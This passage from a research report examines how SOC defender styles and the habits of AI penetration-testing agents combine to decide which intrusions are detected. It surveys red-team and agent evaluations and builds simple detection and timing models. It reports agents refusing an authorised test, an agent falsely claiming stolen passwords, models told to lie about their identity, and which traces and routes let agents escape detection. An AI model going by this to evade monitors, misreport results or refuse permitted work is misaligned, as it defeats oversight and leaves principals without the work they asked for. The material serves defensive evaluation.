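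After about half an hour of introduction and practice, the groups had 50 minutes to watch a replay of recorded working-day traffic. The researchers had inserted two attacks:

- In the Mirai attack, modelled on a well-known network of hijacked devices, the intruder scanned many machines and services, guessed a password for remote login, and took over a machine that then contacted addresses linked to Mirai. It raised several high-priority alerts.
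- In the Exim attack, the intruder looked only for mail servers and exploited a known flaw in the mail software Exim. It raised exactly one high-priority alert, at the exploitation step.

Each group could file up to five reports. A report counted as describing an attack if it named the addresses of both the attacker and the victim. Groups then answered multiple-choice questions about what had happened at each stage. The paper is inconsistent about which half had 32 groups and which had 31, but its percentages fit 32 with the default rules and 31 with the trimmed set.

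| Result | Mirai, default rules | Mirai, trimmed rules | Exim, default rules | Exim, trimmed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that reported the attack | 10 of 32 | 12 of 31 | 9 of 32 | 17 of 31 |
| Of these, identified the scan | 7 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 17 |
| Identified the exploitation | 5 of 10 | 5 of 12 | 8 of 9 | 14 of 17 |
| Identified at least one later activity | 6 of 10 | 8 of 12 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 17 |

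Trimming the rules nearly doubled the share of groups that reported Exim, from 28% to 55% (p = 0.03). The share that reported Mirai rose only from 31% to 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A plausible reason is that analysts with a long queue are more likely to miss an attack that raises a single alert than one that raises several.

Which attack looked stealthier also changed with the rules. With the default rules, one fewer group reported Exim than Mirai, but with the trimmed rules, five more groups reported Exim than Mirai. In the earlier two-by-two table, this is a crossover with an interaction of about 19 points. The evidence is weak because the reversal depends on a gap of one group under the default rules, and a rough calculation from the counts suggests that chance would produce an interaction this large more than a quarter of the time.

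The attacks differed most clearly in what groups understood after finding them. Of the 26 groups that reported Exim, 22 correctly identified the exploitation, compared with 10 of the 22 that reported Mirai. Exim's only alert came from the exploitation. Mirai's successful password guessing raised none, and its alerts came from later steps, such as the victim's contact with suspicious addresses. More groups identified Mirai's broad scan (16 of 22) than Exim's narrow one (5 of 26).

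The Exim result holds up under stricter marking. Three groups ticked two answers about the exploitation, and the researchers gave credit if either was right. Counting all three as wrong would still leave 19 of 26 correct. A bigger limitation is that the two attacks differed in more than where their alerts fell. An exploit against a mail server may be easier to recognise than a guessed password. The participants were students who knew that at least one attack was coming and earned a bonus for finding one. Of their 162 reports, 114 concerned something other than the two attacks.

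### What each side saw in CISA's tests

Tests inside working organisations show how often defenders use the traces they have. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs such tests at an organisation's request, using a red team that imitates real intruders. It has published only a few of the results. In the first, CISA (2023) reported that its team had gained lasting access to a large organisation with mature security and moved between several of its sites.

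CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) gives the most detailed account of both sides, covering about three months at an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation. CISA concluded that the organisation had too little protection on the network and relied too heavily on endpoint detection and response (EDR). EDR is software on each machine that records activity and raises alerts.

| What the red team did | What the organisation could have seen | What the defenders did |
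|---|---|---|
| Sent malicious emails, which led one employee to run two files | An EDR alert | Nobody read the alert, although the files failed to give the team access |
| Moved from a public web server into the internal network | Little, because no working intrusion detection covered that part of the network | Missed the traffic at the time |
| Logged in to Linux servers with stolen keys | Connection summaries, and a key in use at unusual times and for unusual durations | Found much of this activity once they started hunting |
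| Took control of the Windows domain | Unusual requests for credentials | Missed them, because they were not monitoring for such requests |
| Stayed on old machines without EDR | No EDR records | Never found the team there |

The red team entered through a web shell, a hidden page for running commands on a server, which an outsider had left during an earlier security test. CISA considered this so dangerous that it notified the organisation, and that notification started the hunt, rather than an alarm or the defenders' own hypothesis. The defenders took the website off the public internet but left the server running. They declared an incident a week later, when they worked out that the web shell had led to a breach of the internal network.

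Over the following weeks, the defenders cut the red team back to four machines. Network flow data helped them find where the team had moved and how it kept its access. The organisation had no central system for managing Linux accounts, so the defenders had to query every Linux machine by hand for signs of the stolen keys. Eventually both sides agreed that the defenders would stop blocking the team and only report what they saw.

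The same defenders found much of the activity on Linux but missed the intrusion in the Windows domain, partly because they were analysing network flows but not watching for unusual credential requests. The tip also concerned a Linux server, which gave the hunters a reason to start there.

In a second phase, the red team carried out 13 conspicuous actions to provoke a response. It could not fully see how the organisation reacted, so the following are the reactions that the organisation reported:

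- The organisation did not report noticing an internal port scan, although it did identify a tool that the team used to list accounts and machines.
- After a workstation opened an unencrypted session to an outside server, the defenders blocked the traffic but apparently did not identify the workstation.
- Endpoint protection deleted a well-known malicious file from a domain controller. CISA thought that this should have triggered an urgent investigation.
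- The team created new domain administrator accounts without setting off an alert, because somebody had disabled the rule. The same action raised an alert after the organisation switched the rule back on.
- The team used an administrator's account to run programs on several workstations and domain controllers, and the organisation reported no reaction.
- Two of nine employees who saw a simulated ransomware attack reported it, and the defenders then identified every machine that had run it.

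The ransomware result shows that a colleague's report can also start an investigation. In the blocked session, a network-level response stopped the traffic without identifying its source. In a July 2024 advisory on a different organisation, CISA wrote that the defenders understood the full extent of the intrusion only after analysing host, internal network, outgoing network and authentication logs together.

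### The same alerts in two SOCs

CISA came closer to a controlled comparison in 2026, when it attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes the results, which CISA published in August. Organisation A was a government body and Organisation B a water utility. In both, the red team sent malicious emails to employees, gained access to workstations and set off EDR alerts.

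eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that each of three malicious programs raised a medium-severity alert at Organisation B. The defenders isolated the three workstations after about 10, 2 and 20 minutes, which cut off the red team.

At Organisation A, the red team's intrusion triggered low- and medium-severity alerts, but nobody acted on them. They were mixed in with thousands of false positives, some with a higher severity. The red team knew the alerts had arrived because it was reading the security staff's email. Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (2026) reports that the organisation also had several security operations centres that could not see one another's tools. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing*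 (2026) reports that analysts dismissed one real alert as a false positive because they could not identify the server's owner.

Organisation B's defenders responded quickly to the red team's emails but did not see everything that followed. To continue the test, the organisation's IT staff ran a red-team program on a chosen machine, which gave the team the access it would have had if nobody had noticed the emails. From there the team took control of the domain, as it had at Organisation A. The defenders next detected the team when it reached a machine at the edge of the industrial control network, and they isolated that machine.

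The comparison shows that similar traces can lead to containment within 20 minutes or to no response at all. It does not measure defender style, because the two organisations also differed in tools, staffing, procedures and analysts' authority. A trial that recorded only whether the defenders caught the intruder would give the red team at Organisation A the same stealth score as an intruder that raised no alert. Testers can tell these cases apart by logging every alert an AI attack agent sets off, including those no defender opens.

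## How AI attack agents differ in the way they intrude

Two AI attack agents can take over the same server and leave different traces. One may contact 500 machines in ten minutes before picking a target, while the other logs in to three machines over two hours. An agent's behaviour profile is the set of measurable habits that produce these differences. Defender style can affect the ranking of agents only if agents differ in these habits and each agent's habits stay largely the same from one engagement to the next.

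### Six quantities in a behaviour profile

Testers can compute six quantities from the logs of an engagement. The last column names the records that would most clearly show a difference between two agents.

| Quantity | How to count it | Where it shows most |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | Commands run on the company's machines plus requests sent to them, divided by the minutes in which the agent was active | Host records for commands, network records for requests |
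| Machines touched | Different machines contacted and, separately, machines logged in to | Network records for contacts, host records for logins |
| Failed attempts | Refused connections and refused logins | Network records for connections, host records for logins |
| Directness of route | Machines on the shortest route to the goal, divided by machines entered | Host login records from all machines |
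| Parallel activity | Largest number of machines on which the agent was active in the same minute | Network records, or host records collected in one place |
| Choice of tools | Which programs the agent ran, and how often | Host records, and network records if the program's traffic has a recognisable pattern |

If the shortest route to the domain controller passes through four machines and an agent enters 12, its directness is 4/12, or 0.33. An agent that enters five machines on the same network scores 0.8.

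An agent runs many of its commands on the attacker's own machine, where defenders can't see them. Testers who want to predict an agent's exposure therefore have to count its activity on the company's systems, but researchers often use the agent's own log instead. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), describes a score for how closely an agent's reasoning matches across repeated runs, along with counts of how many lines of attack it explored and how often it backtracked. These measures help explain why an agent took a long route, but a defender can notice an abandoned line of attack only if the agent touched one of the company's machines while pursuing it.

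### Eight agents and ten professionals on one network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared agents with people on a large university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets. Ten professionals each agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. The researchers gave the same task to six existing agents and two configurations of their own agent, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model starts sub-agents with instructions written for each task, and a separate module checks their findings. Severe and technically difficult findings scored higher.

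| Agent | Model | Findings submitted | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS A2 | Five supervising models in turn, with Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS A1 | GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

A2 came second among all participants. The other three agents found nothing, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled at early reconnaissance.

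Three rows use GPT-5, so they differ only in the harness, which Lin and colleagues call a scaffold. Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in just under two hours, while ARTEMIS worked for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. An agent that stops after 20 minutes has little time to touch many machines, and a defender who misses it at first has little time to notice it later. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5 solved 48.6% in ARTEMIS and 45.9% in CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. Small tasks may therefore hide differences between harnesses that appear on a large network.

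ARTEMIS also worked on several targets at once, with up to eight sub-agents active and an average of 2.82. When a scan found something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately started a sub-agent on that target. The human professionals couldn't do this, and one of them noted a vulnerable server but never returned to it. But the best professionals tended to dig deeper after finding a weakness, while ARTEMIS usually reported it and moved on. On a defended network, this habit would probably leave a few traces on each of many machines.

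The choice of tools also led agents and people to different machines. Eight of the ten professionals took over a Windows machine through a remote console with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS handled the interface poorly and missed that machine. The professionals gave up on an old server whose web page modern browsers refused to load, but both configurations of ARTEMIS reached it from the command line and broke in.

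None of this establishes which agent a defender would have caught, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions that they would otherwise have blocked. The samples were also too small for statistical tests. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap between A1 and A2 to the strength of the models, but A2, unlike A1, also rotated several supervisors, and either score might change in a second run.

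### What the model contributes and what the harness contributes

Defenders can often recognise a model from its behaviour alone. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy services that attackers could use only after filling in forms, such as a written justification for a change. The decoys also asked for the name of the agent's model. The researchers identified the right model out of 15 in about 90% of runs, compared with 7% by guessing. Much of that accuracy came from agents that gave their real name. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the declared names became unreliable, but the agents' writing still helped to identify them.

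Models also differ in the commands they choose. Pasquini and colleagues cite an earlier system, Trace, which identified the model family behind a penetration-testing agent from its shell commands in 98% of sessions. Trace only had to distinguish seven models in one scenario, so the figure would probably be lower in practice. Outside intrusion work, *Known By Their Actions* (2026) tested whether a website could tell which of 14 models was driving a browser. Its classifier scored between 73% and 79% on four kinds of task, on a measure that penalises both missed and false identifications. Some model families were much easier to recognise than others.

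The harness had less influence on what the agents chose to do. To identify it, Pasquini and colleagues had to measure its mechanics, such as how long it lets a command run, whether it runs several commands at once and how it retries after a refusal. These measurements identified the correct harness out of four candidates in 92% of runs. Together with the ARTEMIS trial, this result suggests that the model mostly determines what an agent tries next, while the harness mostly determines how long the agent works and how much it does at once.

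Recognising an agent is easier than showing that its habits affect detection. A distinctive phrase in a form can reveal the model without making the intrusion any more visible to a SOC. Two agents can also differ in how much they do in parallel and still get the same score. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.6 captured 14 of 27 flags on a commercial training network both as a single agent and as a group of agents working in parallel, so a tester could not tell from the score alone that the two set-ups had behaved differently.

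### Evaluations that describe agents as noisy

Few evaluations have measured how much attention an agent attracts. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that an attacking agent raised many alerts even though it was instructed to be stealthy. The study used Claude Opus 4.6 as the attacker in all its runs against defenders, so those runs can't show whether another model would have raised fewer alerts. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts similarly judged that tools in real use gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces.

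Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, write that no current benchmark tries to measure how an agent keeps a long operation secret or weighs success against the risk of being identified. They work at a US Army research institute and are interested in agents for military use, where an attacker would care about both.

The number of alerts an agent sets off also depends on the SOC's rules, and two agents with the same number may set off different kinds. A tester would learn more from a list of alerts by type than from a total.

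### Tempo in real intrusions

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers the best-documented intrusion run mostly by AI. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic describes as sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People also approved the use of stolen passwords and the final theft of data.

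At its peak, the campaign made several requests per second, but the AI worked on several targets at once, so the rate at each target may have been lower. Three requests a second, spread evenly over 30 targets, would be six a minute at each. Anthropic could see Claude's activity but not the victims' logs. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and trying them would add failed logins to the victims' host records.

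Later figures come from the victims' side. Unit 42, the threat intelligence team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one attacker's AI was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, or almost six a minute. Another campaign ran more than 8,000 commands in 12 days. That averages less than one command every two minutes over the whole period, but the agent may have been just as fast as the first whenever it was active, so the table above divides by active minutes.

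*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Unit 42's own account (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), describes agents that used standard tools but left distinct traces. Faisal reports that these traces included section headers and notes of an agent's reasoning inside its scripts. A defender who opened a script on the affected machine could read those notes, but connection summaries would not contain them.

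Other reports give only the total time. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a case, investigated by Unit 42, in which agents helped an attacker breach a company network in under ten hours. *Threat Actors Uses Agentic AI to Rapidly Compromise Cloud Target* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a lone attacker who took 72 hours to carry out a cloud intrusion that the security firm Sygnia would have expected to take weeks.

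Public cases probably make agents look faster and more conspicuous than they are, because they include only intrusions that somebody discovered. People also steered some of these intrusions, so the pace was partly due to the human attackers.

### Variation between runs of the same agent

An agent seldom takes the same route twice. A model chooses each step partly at random, and *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI penetration-testing tools, gives a simple upper limit on how often two runs can match:

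probability that two runs agree on every decision ≤ κ^L

The probability that an agent takes the same route in two runs is at most κ^L, where L is the number of decisions in a run and κ is the highest probability that any single decision comes out the same way twice. With κ = 0.95 and 100 decisions, the limit is 0.6%. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, helps only a little, since raising κ to 0.97 would still leave the limit below 5%. Results also vary, and *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) notes that repeated runs of the same prototype on the same test network find different weaknesses.

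An agent can vary its route from run to run and still have a stable profile. To test for stability, researchers have to run each agent many times and compare the variation within each agent with the differences between agents. Erdem (2026), in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, did this with four models, all older or smaller than the current leaders. Each model attacked the same server 100 times with the same prompt and harness. The server had a web shop with a database flaw, a remote login with a weak password, and a file service, open to anyone, that contained a list of passwords.

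| Result over 100 runs | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o-mini | qwen2.5-coder 14b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual first target | Web shop | Web shop | File service (82%) | File service (63%) |
| Average number of steps | 11.4 | 16.2 | 24.0 | 11.8 |
| Runs that tried passwords from the file service on the remote login | 0 | 0 | 49 | 57 |
| Runs that exploited all three services | 61 | 85 | 56 | 25 |
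| Different sequences of attack stages | 28 | 48 | 98 | 69 |

GPT-4o-mini almost never repeated a sequence of stages, yet it opened with the file service in 82 of 100 runs. In 49 of its 56 fully successful runs, it kept exploring until it reached the 25-step limit. When its successful runs are randomly paired with those of Claude or qwen, the GPT-4o-mini run is longer at least 93% of the time.

The other three models' runs did not differ reliably in length. Among successful runs, Gemini's were about as long as Claude's and qwen's. Much of the gap in average length came from runs that ended early. Overloaded Anthropic servers cut 39 Claude runs short. Erdem also mistakenly ran Claude at a higher temperature than the other models, which is a reason not to compare its count of sequences with theirs.

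So a profile can be stable in one respect and not in another. The four models in this study split into two pairs by first target, and one differed from the rest in its number of steps. The evidence comes from one easy server, where all four found their first weakness within about 30 seconds, and the harness pushed a model onwards when it got stuck. Longer intrusions on larger networks leave more room for variation. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took about a third of its median time, a gap as wide as the one between its median and GPT-6 Astra's.

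Faults in the test set-up can also make an agent look unstable. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Claude Opus 4.5 captured at most one flag in eight of its ten runs on the training network because connections dropped or tools hung. Its best run captured eight flags.

### Changes with the prompt and the budget

Erdem's prompt listed the attack stages in order, with the web shop before the file service. Claude and Gemini usually started with the web shop, while the other two models usually started with the file service. The prompt's order therefore influenced some models more than others.

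Lin and colleagues tested the effect of more precise prompts by asking ARTEMIS A1 to find four weaknesses it had missed, with five levels of hints and up to two hours per level. With the most detailed hints, it submitted four findings in total and found three of the four targets. When the hints named only the machine to look at, it submitted ten findings and found one target. Each combination of weakness and hint level was run only once, so the figures are rough, but the agent was much less direct when it had less guidance.

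Prompts can also change how an agent reacts to a trap. Pasquini and colleagues cite a test in which an agent recognised honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt described what to look for, and in 19% when it did not. A tester who changes the prompt between trials may therefore in effect be testing a different agent, even if the model and harness stay the same.

A larger budget lets an agent take more steps or process more text, which mostly affects agents that would otherwise be cut off. In Erdem's study, 72 GPT-4o-mini runs reached the step limit, so a higher limit would probably have made that model's profile even more distinct. Codex stopped by itself within 20 minutes and would hardly have used more time. Totals such as machines touched and failed attempts should grow with the budget, while actions per minute need not change. These are predictions, because neither study varied the budget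 while keeping everything else the same.

Erdem's harness gave qwen the whole history of the run but the other three models only about the last five exchanges. Erdem suggests that longer history or more steps may explain why some models reused passwords. History alone can't explain it, because GPT-4o-mini reused passwords in 49 runs and Gemini in none, though their histories were equally short. The order of attack probably matters more, because a model that opens the file service first already has the passwords when it reaches the remote login.

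### A comparison with human attackers

Researchers have also studied how much a human attacker's behaviour depends on the individual. In *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025) studied 33 cybersecurity professionals, each of whom attacked a simulated company network for two eight-hour days. A language model sorted the alerts from a network detection tool into 11 categories of technique and found 1,964 technique uses, 71% of them reconnaissance. Techniques that leave traces only in host records were probably undercounted.

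The study attributes 25.5% of the variance in these counts to stable differences between people. The figure is an intraclass correlation:

share = variance between people ÷ (variance between people + variance within people)

The remaining 74.5% is variation in how often the same person uses different techniques, since someone may scan hundreds of times and steal data once. It does not measure whether that person would behave the same way in a second attack, which is what Erdem asked about models, so the two results can't establish whether people or AI agents are more consistent.

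The percentage may also be an artefact. Kim and colleagues report a standard deviation between people of 1.06, which is a variance of about 1.12. Dividing that variance by the sum of itself and 3.29 gives 25.5%. Statisticians use 3.29 as a constant within-person variance in models of yes-or-no outcomes, but this study modelled counts. The match suggests, but doesn't prove, that the researchers used this constant. If they did, they didn't measure the 74.5% within-person share.

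A person one standard deviation above the average used techniques about 2.9 times as often as the average person with the same background and test scores. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking scanned less and moved between machines more, while experts and less experienced participants did not differ significantly. With 33 people and many comparisons, the links between particular traits and behaviors are tentative. But the overall differences in activity are large, and they give some reason to expect stable profiles in human attackers too.

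### Why systematic exposure needs a stable profile

Saying that a defender style systematically exposes an agent implies that it will do so again. That prediction holds only if the agent's relevant behavior stays the same.

In the earlier invented example, responders catch 90% of noisy intrusions and 30% of quiet ones, while hunters catch 50% of noisy ones and 70% of quiet ones. Suppose two agents, A and B, are each noisy in some runs and quiet in others.

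| Share of noisy runs | A caught by responders / hunters | B caught by responders / hunters | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 90%, B 10% | 84% / 52% | 36% / 68% | 64 points |
| A 60%, B 40% | 66% / 58% | 54% / 62% | 16 points |
| A 50%, B 50% | 60% / 60% | 60% / 60% | 0 points |

The interaction equals 80 points multiplied by the difference between the agents' shares of noisy runs. In the last row, defender style still matters a great deal in each engagement, because a noisy run is much more likely to end badly against a responder. But the agents are equally noisy over many runs, so style affects the outcomes of particular runs without favoring either agent. A tester who saw one noisy run by B and one quiet run by A could easily conclude that the agents differ.

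Only the habits that defenders react to need to be stable. GPT-4o-mini's preference for the file service would matter to a defender who watches that service closely, however much the rest of the agent's route varied, but not to one who only counts how many machines an intruder contacts.

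## How style and behaviour combine to decide who is caught

An agent with a stable profile can do consistently well against one defender and badly against another, but the result also depends on where each defender looks and how soon it acts. A small model shows how the agent's habits and the defender's style combine. Its numbers are invented, so it can show what a crossover requires but not how often one occurs.

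### Traces multiplied by attention

An intrusion can leave traces in both network records and host records. For each kind of record, the agent has a trace strength, v, the chance that a defender who read all such records carefully would recognise the intrusion. The defender has a coverage, w, from 0 for records they never open to 1 for complete attention. The chance of catching the agent through that kind of record is v × w, and the chance of missing it there is 1 − v × w.

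The agent escapes only if the defender misses it in both kinds of record. If the chances are independent, so that a miss in one kind makes a miss in the other neither more nor less likely, they multiply:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − vₙwₙ) × (1 − vₕwₕ)

Here n stands for network and h for host. Any further kind of record adds another factor of the same form.

Agent A scans widely and leaves traces with a strength of 0.8 in network records and 0.2 in host records. Agent B works mostly inside a few machines, and its trace strengths are the reverse. Defender N's coverage is 0.9 for network records and 0.2 for host records, and defender H's is the reverse.

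When N faces A, it has a 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 chance of catching A through network records and a 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 chance through host records. The chance that N misses A in both is (1 − 0.72) × (1 − 0.04) = 0.27, so N catches A 73% of the time. When H faces A, the chance of a miss is 0.82 in network records and 0.84 in host records. These multiply to 0.69, so H catches A only 31% of the time.

| | Defender N | Defender H |
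|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 73% | 31% |
| Agent B | 31% | 73% |

A tester who hired only defender N would rank agent B as stealthier by 42 percentage points, and one who hired only defender H would rank agent A as stealthier by the same margin. Averaged over both defenders, the agents tie at 52%. The same arithmetic applies to alert-driven responders and threat hunters if the two kinds of record are events that raised an alert and events that did not.

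Testers can roughly estimate a defender's coverage from the share of searches that go to each kind of record. Trace strengths for AI attack agents are harder to obtain. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026), an evaluation of agents that simulate attackers, leaves their detectability to future work. Its logs do record promising evidence, such as repeated use of PowerShell, attempts to read the Windows process that holds credentials, and logins with stolen password hashes. The next step would be to measure which of these actions reliably raise alerts.

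### What a crossover requires

For agents A and B, the formula reduces to a simple difference, because the terms that contain both coverages are equal and cancel:

chance of catching A − chance of catching B = 0.6 × (wₙ − wₕ)

Any defender, expert or beginner, who covers network records better than host records catches A more often than B. The difference is 0.6 times the gap between the two coverages, which comes to 42 points for N (0.6 × 0.7) and 6 points for a defender with coverages of 0.6 and 0.5 (0.6 × 0.1).

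The interaction therefore depends on the product of two differences, one between the agents and one between the defenders. If the agents' trace strengths were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, and the defenders' coverages were 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.9 and 0.2, the interaction would shrink from 84 points to 4. These smaller differences may well be closer to reality, since the hunters that researchers have interviewed often mixed methods and built their own alarms.

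If one agent leaves weaker traces than another in every kind of record, changing the defender cannot reverse their ranking. For example, an agent with trace strengths of 0.1 and 0.2 is harder to catch than A or B for any defender who reads both kinds of record, so the choice of defender changes only the size of its lead.

A defender who covers everything better than a colleague doesn't give the same guarantee. The better defender catches each agent more often, so the two defenders can't change places, but the agents still can:

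| | Stronger defender (network 0.9, host 0.3) | Weaker defender (network 0.1, host 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 74% | 13% |
| Agent B | 38% | 22% |

The stronger defender is better with both network and host records, but its advantage is larger with network records, while the weaker one leans slightly towards host records. Replacing a weak defender with a strong one can therefore reverse the ranking of the agents, even though the two defenders differ in strength as well as style.

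### The race between detection and the goal

The formula counts a catch in the eighth hour the same as one in the first, but a catch helps little once the agent has reached its goal. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) describes the race between attacker and defender with three durations. Protection time is how long the attacker needs to succeed, detection time is how long the defender takes to recognise the intrusion, and reaction time is how long the defender then takes to make the system safe. The defender wins if detection time plus reaction time is shorter than protection time.

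In an invented example, a fast agent needs 60 minutes to reach its goal, and its scan raises an alarm after five. A responder opens the alarm at minute 15 and disconnects the machine at minute 20. If the defender is instead a thorough hunter working through login records, they don't reach the agent's logins until minute 90, then spend 40 more minutes finding every machine the agent controls. A slow agent needs seven hours, logs in to one machine at a time and raises no alarm. The hunter notices its logins after three hours and shuts it out an hour later.

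| Agent | Time needed for the goal | Responder contains it | Hunter contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60 minutes | At minute 20, in time | At minute 130, too late |
| Slow | 420 minutes | Never | At minute 240, in time |

The responder wins against the fast agent only if it has no second way in by minute 20.

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, give a formula for a race in which both sides act at random times. Suppose the agent takes *a* steps an hour on average and the defender checks the network *c* times an hour. The next event is a step by the agent with probability a ÷ (a + c). An agent that needs n steps must win this draw n times in a row:

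chance of n steps before the next check = (a ÷ (a + c))ⁿ

With two steps per check, as in the paper's experiments, an agent completes a two-step route 44% of the time and a five-step route 13% of the time. Agents that take direct routes are therefore much more likely to finish in this model.

The formula also partly explains why speed helps an agent against some defenders and not others. A hunter who checks once an hour does so whatever the agent does, so an agent that speeds up from two steps an hour to eight raises its chance of finishing a five-step route from 13% to 55%. A responder checks when an alarm goes off, and a faster agent sets off more alarms. If the number of checks is proportional to the agent's speed, the chance stays at 13% whether the agent speeds up or slows down. Against the hunter, slowing down to one step every two hours cuts the chance to 0.4%.

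Under strict proportion the responder can't tell the two agents apart, so there is an interaction but no crossover. Many alert rules react more sharply. A rule that fires when an account logs in to nine machines within five minutes never fires for an agent that spreads the same logins over a day, so the slow agent can be more successful against the responder than the fast one.

Real intrusions vary widely in speed. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal intruders in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to move from the first machine to another, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises incidents that the firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between break-in and detection, and 122 days for espionage. A team that hunts once a week therefore has many chances to find a spy but almost none to stop a criminal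 who spreads within half an hour. Kutscher advises companies to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, which favours quick responders. Hunters also have limited time, because many companies delete their logs after 90 days, while some intruders stay for nearly 400. These figures mostly describe human attackers who were eventually discovered, so they indicate the range of speeds that defenders must handle rather than the speed of AI agents.

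Early detection helps little without an effective response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes runs where Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated company network that had an AI defender. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, while Opus 4.6 as defender needed about two hours. Against alias2-mini, the attacker still compromised 11 machines, as many as with no defender at all, and took 4 hours 45 minutes instead of 4 hours 11 minutes. The small model changed none of the passwords the attacker was using, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own machine. Opus 4.6 changed the domain passwords, which limited the attacker to six machines and lengthened the attack to 12 hours. The attacker still won, because the defender had left the factory password on the monitoring system, whose logs contained the new passwords. Each pairing ran only once, so the exact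 times mean little, but detecting the attacker about six times faster clearly did not decide the outcome.

False alarms also delay a defender's response to real attacks. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that its automated attacker may have gained time while the defending software dealt with harmless alerts.

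The timing of detections can remove a crossover as well as create one. Suppose agent A is so fast that only 40% of its detections come early enough to stop it, while every detection of B comes in time. N then stops A in 29% of engagements and B in 31%, and H stops A in 12% and B in 73%. A now does better than B against both defenders, although N still detects A far more often than it detects B.

### Guarding the shortest path

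A defender who can't watch every machine has to guess the agent's route, and Kouam and Rass compare three ways of guessing. They model a network as an attack graph, in which each point is a weakness or a compromised machine and each line is a step the attacker could take next. The attacker is already somewhere inside. The defender protects a few points and is certain to detect any attacker who passes through them. One defender protects points on the shortest path to the target, another picks points at random, and the optimal defender calculates which points leave the attacker the smallest chance of success.

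On the 16-point graph of a warehouse robot, the shortest-path defender does as well as the optimal one when each can protect only one point, because both pick the same bottleneck. That point lies on every path from one entrance to three of the four targets. When each protects five points, the attacker succeeds 16.7% of the time against the shortest-path defender and 2.5% against the optimal one. On average, random protection lets through about twice as many attacks as optimal protection.

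The other large graph represents Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application. The graph has 33 points, four largely separate lines of attack and no common bottleneck. Protecting more points on the shortest path hardly helps, because the attacker switches to a parallel path. The optimal defender protects shared components, such as a database that two lines of attack pass through. With five protected points, the attacker succeeds 27.5% of the time against the shortest-path defender and 9% of the time against the optimal one.

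An experiment in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, with AI agents on both sides, fits this result. On a small network with no defender, the attacker captured all six flags. When an agent defended the main web server, the attacker broke in through a second web server with the same flaw and still captured four. On a network of 30 machines, the attacker captured 18 to 21 flags when one machine was defended and 20 when none was. Defenders that secured every machine held the attacker to zero on both networks, mainly by closing off access before it arrived. The experiment therefore supports the argument about routes more than any claim about detection.

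Kouam and Rass let their attacker plan a good route but don't compare different kinds of attacker. A simple extension shows how route habits could produce a crossover. Three routes lead to a server. One defender watches only the shortest and catches 90% of the intruders who use it. Another watches all three and catches 30% of the intruders on each. A direct agent always takes the shortest route, while a wandering agent tries two randomly chosen routes before it gets through.

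| | Watches the shortest route | Watches all three |
|---|---|---|
| Direct agent | 90% caught | 30% caught |
| Wandering agent | 60% caught | 51% caught |

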